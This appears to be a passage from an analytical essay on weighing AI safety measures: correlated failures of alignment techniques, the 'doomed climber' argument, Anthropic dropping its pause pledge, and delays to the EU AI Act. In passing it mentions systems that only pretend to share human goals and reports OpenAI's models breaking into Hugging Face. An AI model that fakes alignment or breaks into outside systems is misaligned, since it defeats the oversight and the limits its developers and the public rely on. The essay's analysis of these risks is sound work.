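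Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the accident has a 20% chance of happening, and if it happens, each of five measures independently has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each measure still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%. Funders can also do better than they would with independent measures. If five measures with a 10% chance each would succeed in different political situations, and only one of those situations can arise, the chance that one succeeds is 50%.

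A threshold applied to each measure separately gives the same result for the group with a 50% chance as for the one with a 10% chance, because the individual measures have the same chances in both. If the measures are independent, adding a fifth raises the overall chance of success by 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6 percentage points. If all five depend entirely on one condition, the fifth adds nothing, and the money for it would be better spent elsewhere.

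The same arithmetic applies to technical safeguards that rely on defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection that are unlikely to fail at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail in only one in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, the chance of disaster is still 10%, so a single technique that failed 1% of the time would be safer than all ten.

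They then compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend, and check each against seven conditions that could make it fail. Three of the cheapest train a model on feedback from people, another AI, or a weaker model. The same five conditions could make all three fail. In one, the system only pretends to share human goals, and in another, its good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. Combining the three therefore adds much less safety than combining three techniques with different weaknesses would.

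Debate and representation engineering are less similar, and as a pair they do better. In debate, two AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that go with traits such as dishonesty. In Dung and Mai's table, at least one of the two techniques avoids each condition except the last, which is good behaviour that doesn't carry over. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and nobody has shown that the two techniques would work together in a leading model.

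Dung and Mai conclude that a technique can deserve priority even if it fails more often, provided it fails in different circumstances. As an invented example, suppose a company's existing techniques all fail in one situation, which has a 10% chance of arising. A new technique that fails 5% of the time, but only in that situation, would reduce the overall chance of failure to 5%. One that fails 30% of the time, independently of the rest, would reduce it to 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%.

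### When failure does damage

A badly drafted licensing law could be struck down in court and put legislators off the subject for years. When failure does harm, a measure needs a higher chance of success to break even. With a cost of 10 and a value of 1,000, a harm of 500 on failure raises the break-even chance from 1% to (10 + 500)/(1,000 + 500), or 34%, which is higher than most long shots can reach.

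The 34% threshold applies to someone deciding whether an attempt should happen at all. If the attempt will happen anyway, a supporter who makes success more likely also makes the harmful failure less likely. Raising the chance of success from 0.02 to 0.10 is then worth 0.08 × (1,000 + 500) − 10, or 110. But if nobody would make the attempt without the grant, the grant leads to an expected loss of 360. So a grant for the same treaty could be a good idea or a bad one, depending on whether governments have already committed to negotiating.

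### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that the surer measure may do harm. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from eventually falling. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would fall from much higher and die instead of breaking a few bones.

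Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they postpone that failure while the technology improves.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

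It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, because sterilised instruments, unlike AI systems, don't become more dangerous every year.

The argument doesn't fail if the first premise is slightly too strong. Suppose that a measure will either prevent failure or delay it, and that an early failure would cause a loss of 100 and a late one a loss of 1,000. The measure reduces the expected loss only if its chance of preventing failure is above 90%. If a late failure would cause a loss of only 125, a chance above 20% is enough. The required chance therefore depends on how fast the danger grows during the delay.

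Of the three kinds of reply that Cappelen and colleagues consider, one comes from optimists, who reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety takes fine control that causing damage doesn't require, and that even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, a brief lapse would eventually allow a disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that safeguards could hold forever against a growing danger. They are weaker if governments stop the danger from growing at some point, because safety would then only have to catch up with a fixed level of danger.

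A second reply is mitigation, which means expecting failures and limiting their damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary precautions such as antiviral drugs, but they think repairing a catastrophe is even harder than preventing one. They also concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, since a climber can grab them on the way down. Some AI safeguards may work similarly. For example, a company that can shut a system down within seconds has made failures both rarer and smaller.

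Holists, the third group, say it is a mistake to look only at the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack much worse, because that attack is now on the town, but people clearly should save it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters will happen regardless. The loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself, and if AI looks safe, it may attract more money and become dangerous sooner.

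The holists seem to have the stronger case, because the argument for refusing the climber chalk works only if an early failure changes what happens next. The refusal saves her life if she breaks an ankle and gives up climbing, but it only adds a broken ankle if she returns the following week with chalk from somebody else. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and then carried on. Nobody died in that incident, and a disaster with 10,000 deaths would surely provoke a stronger reaction. But a plan that relies on such a disaster to produce restraint is itself a long shot, and the loss of life would be horrifying.

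Even a reader who rejects the conclusion should consider the third premise when comparing measures. It counts against tests that reassure a company enough to build something more powerful, but not against a halt, which would stop the company from building it. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow from their argument. If a test prevents harm worth 10 but has a 5% chance of creating false confidence that leads to harm worth 100, its net value is 10 − 5 = 5, half of what should otherwise be compared with the value of a long shot.

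### Three attitudes to risk

People who agree on all these figures can still choose differently because their attitudes to risk differ. In a footnote, Fernandez and colleagues list three such attitudes, taken from work by Fischer on animal sentience. An invented example shows how the attitudes differ. A law on reporting accidents has a 60% chance of success, is worth 50 if it succeeds, and does no harm if it fails. A treaty is worth 1,000 if it succeeds and does harm of 50 if it fails, and its chance of success is between 2% and 18%, with a best guess of 10%. Both measures cost the same.

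*Expected value maximisation* favours the treaty, which is worth 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 50 = 55 on average, compared with 30 for the law. The treaty remains the better choice as long as its chance of success is above about 7.6%. Fernandez and colleagues unusually describe this attitude as a preference for interventions that are more likely to produce concrete, measurable results, and suggest that it may go with a concern for feasibility. Expected value maximisation in the ordinary sense doesn't include that preference, and here it selects the less feasible measure.

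*Ambiguity aversion* means avoiding options whose odds are unclear. It favours the law, because the top of the range for the treaty's chance of success is nine times the bottom. An ambiguity-averse person might still support a long shot with a well-established 5% chance, but refuse a measure whose chance could be anything from 2% to 18%.

*Worst-case aversion* ranks options by how bad their worst result could be. If we count only the harm the measures themselves could do, this again favours the law, because the treaty could do harm of 50 and the law can't do any. But both measures are meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. If either could fail and the catastrophe could follow, their worst cases are nearly the same, and a strict worst-case ranking hardly separates them. A milder version, which gives very bad results extra weight but still counts the others, would favour whichever measure reduces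 the chance of catastrophe more, and that could easily be the treaty.

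## What happens to the odds after a measure is adopted?

A government can pass a safety law and then repeal it, postpone it or stop enforcing it. Philosophers who write about feasibility distinguish accessibility from stability. An outcome is accessible if some action open to an agent could bring it about, and stable if it would then last. On why stability matters, Lawford-Smith reports that Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit think political philosophers should pay more attention to whether ordinary people can sustain an arrangement once it exists, and that for Gerald Cohen the crucial question was whether we can change institutions so that they in turn change people.

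Cohen's question applies to company safety tests. Engineers who resent a new test may skip it in the first busy month. But once they have run it on ten models, they may come to think that releasing an untested model is careless. The test would then be less likely to be dropped in its third year than in its first.

To count as stable, a measure only has to last as long as its supporters intend. Lawford-Smith accepts that a transitional arrangement can be worth pursuing even though it won't last. For example, a six-month pause that ends on schedule, after a legislature has used the time to pass a law, counts as stable.

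Small yearly risks add up quickly. If a rule has a 90% chance of surviving each year, it has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of lasting five years and about a 35% chance of lasting ten. To have a 90% chance of lasting five years, it would need about a 98% chance of surviving each year. These figures assume that the risk is the same every year, but it rarely is, and it is often highest just before the rule starts to cost somebody money.

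How much an early end matters depends on the measure. On average, the rule with a 90% chance of surviving each year would complete about 3.7 of the five years. If that rule were a duty to report accidents, it would still provide most of its benefit. But a halt to AI development that ended a year before researchers learned to control the dangerous systems might achieve almost nothing.

A measure must last long enough to count as carried out, so the overall odds should include its chance of survival in the factor for carrying it out. If a law has an 80% chance of starting properly and a 59% chance of then lasting five years, its chance of being carried out is 0.8 × 0.59, or about 47%.

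### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, and it would pause training and release if it couldn't get them ready in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes the pledge to pause.

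Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause is competition. It argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who doubted that one-sided commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

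Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons. The company had hoped that each threshold would produce agreement about the danger, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but a pass doesn't show that the risk is high. Governments had also moved slowly, and a company acting alone might be unable to build some safeguards for more capable models. The research institute RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

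Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the revision, thinks the pledge had also begun to distort the company's view of its own models. If staff had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the pledge would have triggered a ruinous pause. Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this put staff under enormous pressure to find that models hadn't crossed them, though he doesn't think they made unreasonable calls.

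Critics mostly object to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its word. But he says people had relied on the promises, and breaking them makes later coordination among companies and governments harder. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will weaken their policies, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a pledge Anthropic wouldn't have kept.

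The pledge had been getting weaker for some time. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

The pledge was feasible as long as Anthropic could either build the required safeguards or stop. It did build the safeguards it needed in 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. It probably couldn't have built the ones for much more capable models, at least alone and within the two years or so that Karnofsky thought it might have. But it could always have stopped. When it dropped the pledge, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that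 no single company could slow down without help from regulators. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that nine months later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models by its own decision. The old pledge might have required a pause of years, which would have cost far more, but a higher cost would not have made the pledge infeasible.

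The pledge was also badly designed. Anthropic had left the safeguards for later models largely undefined, its tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the people judging the tests worked for the company that would have to pause. Anthropic could have fixed some of these faults and kept a duty to pause, for instance by letting outsiders judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. It therefore abandoned the pledge by choice, because it believed that pausing unilaterally would do more harm than good. It may be right, but describing its new commitments as "more realistic" presents a judgement about desirability as one about feasibility.

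### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its parts take effect on different dates. Some of its most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies that sell these systems must manage the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the software. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

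An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the first duties would have begun.

The European Commission's main argument for a delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The expert committees responsible for turning the Act's general duties into detailed instructions were running late. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had already asked for a two-year postponement. Civil-society groups objected that a delay would leave people unprotected against systems the Act treats as dangerous.

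The original dates were difficult to meet but not strictly infeasible. A company can meet its duties without official standards, which only give it a legal presumption that it has complied. Without them, compliance costs more and companies can't be sure they have done enough, which is hardest on small firms. Most of the fault lies in the design, because legislators fixed the dates in law while the standards depended on committees they didn't control. Moving the dates was still a choice, since the Act allowed the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards were late, and legislators could have kept the original date for duties such as record-keeping, which depend less on technical detail.

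Unlike Anthropic, the EU has kept the commitment and changed only the date. But the delay will leave more high-risk systems outside the rules even after the duties begin, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their makers change them significantly. The delay also illustrates the weakness Silva saw in sunrise laws, which a later legislature can alter before they take effect. Forecasters should allow for a second postponement, because companies will have much the same reasons to ask for one in 2027.

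### Grading promises in advance

Outsiders could have spotted some of these problems earlier. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way to grade policies like Anthropic's from A to F on seven criteria. One criterion is feasibility, by which they mean how difficult the commitments are to meet. Graders would ask:

- whether the necessary science and technology exist, or will exist by the time the company needs them, and whether anyone else has already done what the company promises;
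- whether the company has staff with the right knowledge and experience, or partners who do;
- whether it has set realistic deadlines and provided enough money and people.

If a commitment depends on unusual cooperation or favourable treatment from regulators, graders would also consider whether the company has the political influence to get it. The purpose is to avoid relying on a safeguard that later proves impossible. Protection from the best state hackers would have received a very poor grade in 2024, when Anthropic's policy still seemed to promise something close to it.

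Alaga and colleagues grade feasibility separately from compliance (the likelihood that a company will keep its commitments) and credibility (the likelihood that the commitments, if kept, would keep the risks acceptable). Otherwise, a company could get top marks by promising very little. Version 3.0 would probably score higher than its predecessors on feasibility and lower on credibility. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric doesn't weight the criteria, so it can't be used to judge whether that was a good trade.

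The rubric doesn't seem to have become a standard tool. Williams and Freund, writing for the same institute, discuss some of the same topics without giving grades. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, but uses its own indicators. The sample grades in the original paper are for five imaginary policies, and it is unclear whether anyone has published feasibility grades for real ones using the rubric.

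### Paying to find out first

When the odds are uncertain, people can sometimes improve a plan by testing the measure before they commit to it. Suppose that introducing a safety measure across an industry costs 10, and that the measure is worth 40 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. With a 0.2 chance of working, the expected value is

0.2 × 40 − 10 = −2

so a funder should refuse. Now suppose that a trial at one company costs 1 and reveals whether the measure works. The funder pays for the full rollout only if it does, and the plan is worth

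0.2 × (40 − 10) − 1 = +5

The measure is no more likely to work than before. The funder does better because, in four cases out of five, it saves the 10 it would have wasted.

This assumes the trial is never wrong. If it were right only 80% of the time, both for measures that work and for measures that don't, the plan would be worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 30 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 2.2. Below about 64% accuracy, the plan's value would be negative.

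The funder must also be willing to stop after a bad result. People who have spent a year on a trial often find it hard to accept that it failed. If the funder went ahead anyway half the time, the plan's value would fall to 1. If the funder always went ahead, the plan would lose 3, the original loss of 2 plus the cost of the trial.

Success at one company may not carry over to others. The companies that volunteer for a trial are probably the keenest, so a test that works well for them may work badly at a company that resents it. Some measures, such as an international halt, are impossible to try on a small scale.

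A short trial also can't show how long a measure will last. Suppose the 40 units of value arrive at 8 a year over five years, and the measure has a 90% chance of surviving each year. If the measure works, its expected value is then about 29.5 units, and the plan with the trial is worth 2.9 instead of 5.

### When waiting costs too much

The example also assumes that success is still worth 40 after the trial. It will be worth less if the danger grows or the measure becomes outdated in the meantime. If the measure has a 0.2 chance of working, the funder can tolerate a large drop in that value, because the plan is worthwhile as long as success is worth more than 15 after the trial.

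It is different for a measure that the funder would be willing to introduce immediately. Let p be its chance of working, c the cost of the rollout, t the cost of the trial, and d the value that a successful measure loses through waiting. A perfect trial is then better than an immediate rollout when

(1 − p) × c > t + p × d

The left side is the average amount of money the trial saves, and the right side is the cost of the trial plus the loss from delay. If p is 0.6 and the other figures stay the same, the trial saves 4 on average, so it is worth running only if waiting loses less than 5 of the 40 units. If p is 0.9, the trial saves 1 on average and costs 1, so any delay makes it a mistake.

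Anthropic faced this problem when assessing the risk of biological weapons. It supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models would help people without expert training, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. The company introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Acting before it had proof was reasonable because nobody could undo an attack, while the safeguards were affordable and the company could relax them later.

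A staged rollout can avoid much of the delay. Suppose the funder introduces the measure in five stages that cost 2 each, and the first stage shows whether it works. The plan is worth 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 2 = 4.4, slightly less than the 5 for a separate trial. But if waiting for the trial would reduce the value of success by more than 3, the staged rollout is better. A staged rollout works only for measures that people can stop partway. An inspection treaty, for example, can't easily be withdrawn once the first ten countries have signed it.

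### Review dates, fallbacks and reasons to stop

Most measures are adopted without a decisive trial, so their designers need a way to notice failure later. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and commission an outside check of its procedures about once a year. Alaga and colleagues recommend that a company also state the conditions under which its policy is valid and the points at which it must update the policy before continuing.

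Reviews can also weaken a measure, because each one is a chance to drop something inconvenient. The changelog in Anthropic's July 2026 edition of the policy lists nine versions in less than three years, four of them after version 3.0. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits. He thinks rigid promises can commit a company to actions that turn out to be bad for safety. That is a fair point in a fast-changing field, but it is a better argument for deciding in advance who may change a promise, and on what evidence, than for leaving the decision to the company that made it.

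Anthropic has kept a weaker version of its old pledge. If it has a clear lead in developing an extremely capable model, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Both promises require evidence about rivals that a company seldom has, and Karnofsky expects them to do little good or harm as written. Outside inspectors who could compare the companies would make the promises much more useful.

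Karnofsky is more hopeful about outside review of the risk reports. Anthropic must arrange a review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information, but it has started pilots well before that requirement applies. Karnofsky says the future requirement pushes Anthropic to practise now and shows potential reviewers that there will be work for them. He admits that it should ideally take effect somewhat earlier.

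Conditions for stopping a project need the most careful design, because the people who apply them often want the project to continue. Anthropic's old threshold combined an ambiguous test with an enormous penalty, and the company judged the results itself. A company would find it easier to apply a condition honestly if the automatic response were smaller. For example, it could delay a single release for thirty days whenever its tests were inconclusive, while outside reviewers examined the evidence and decided whether to extend the delay.
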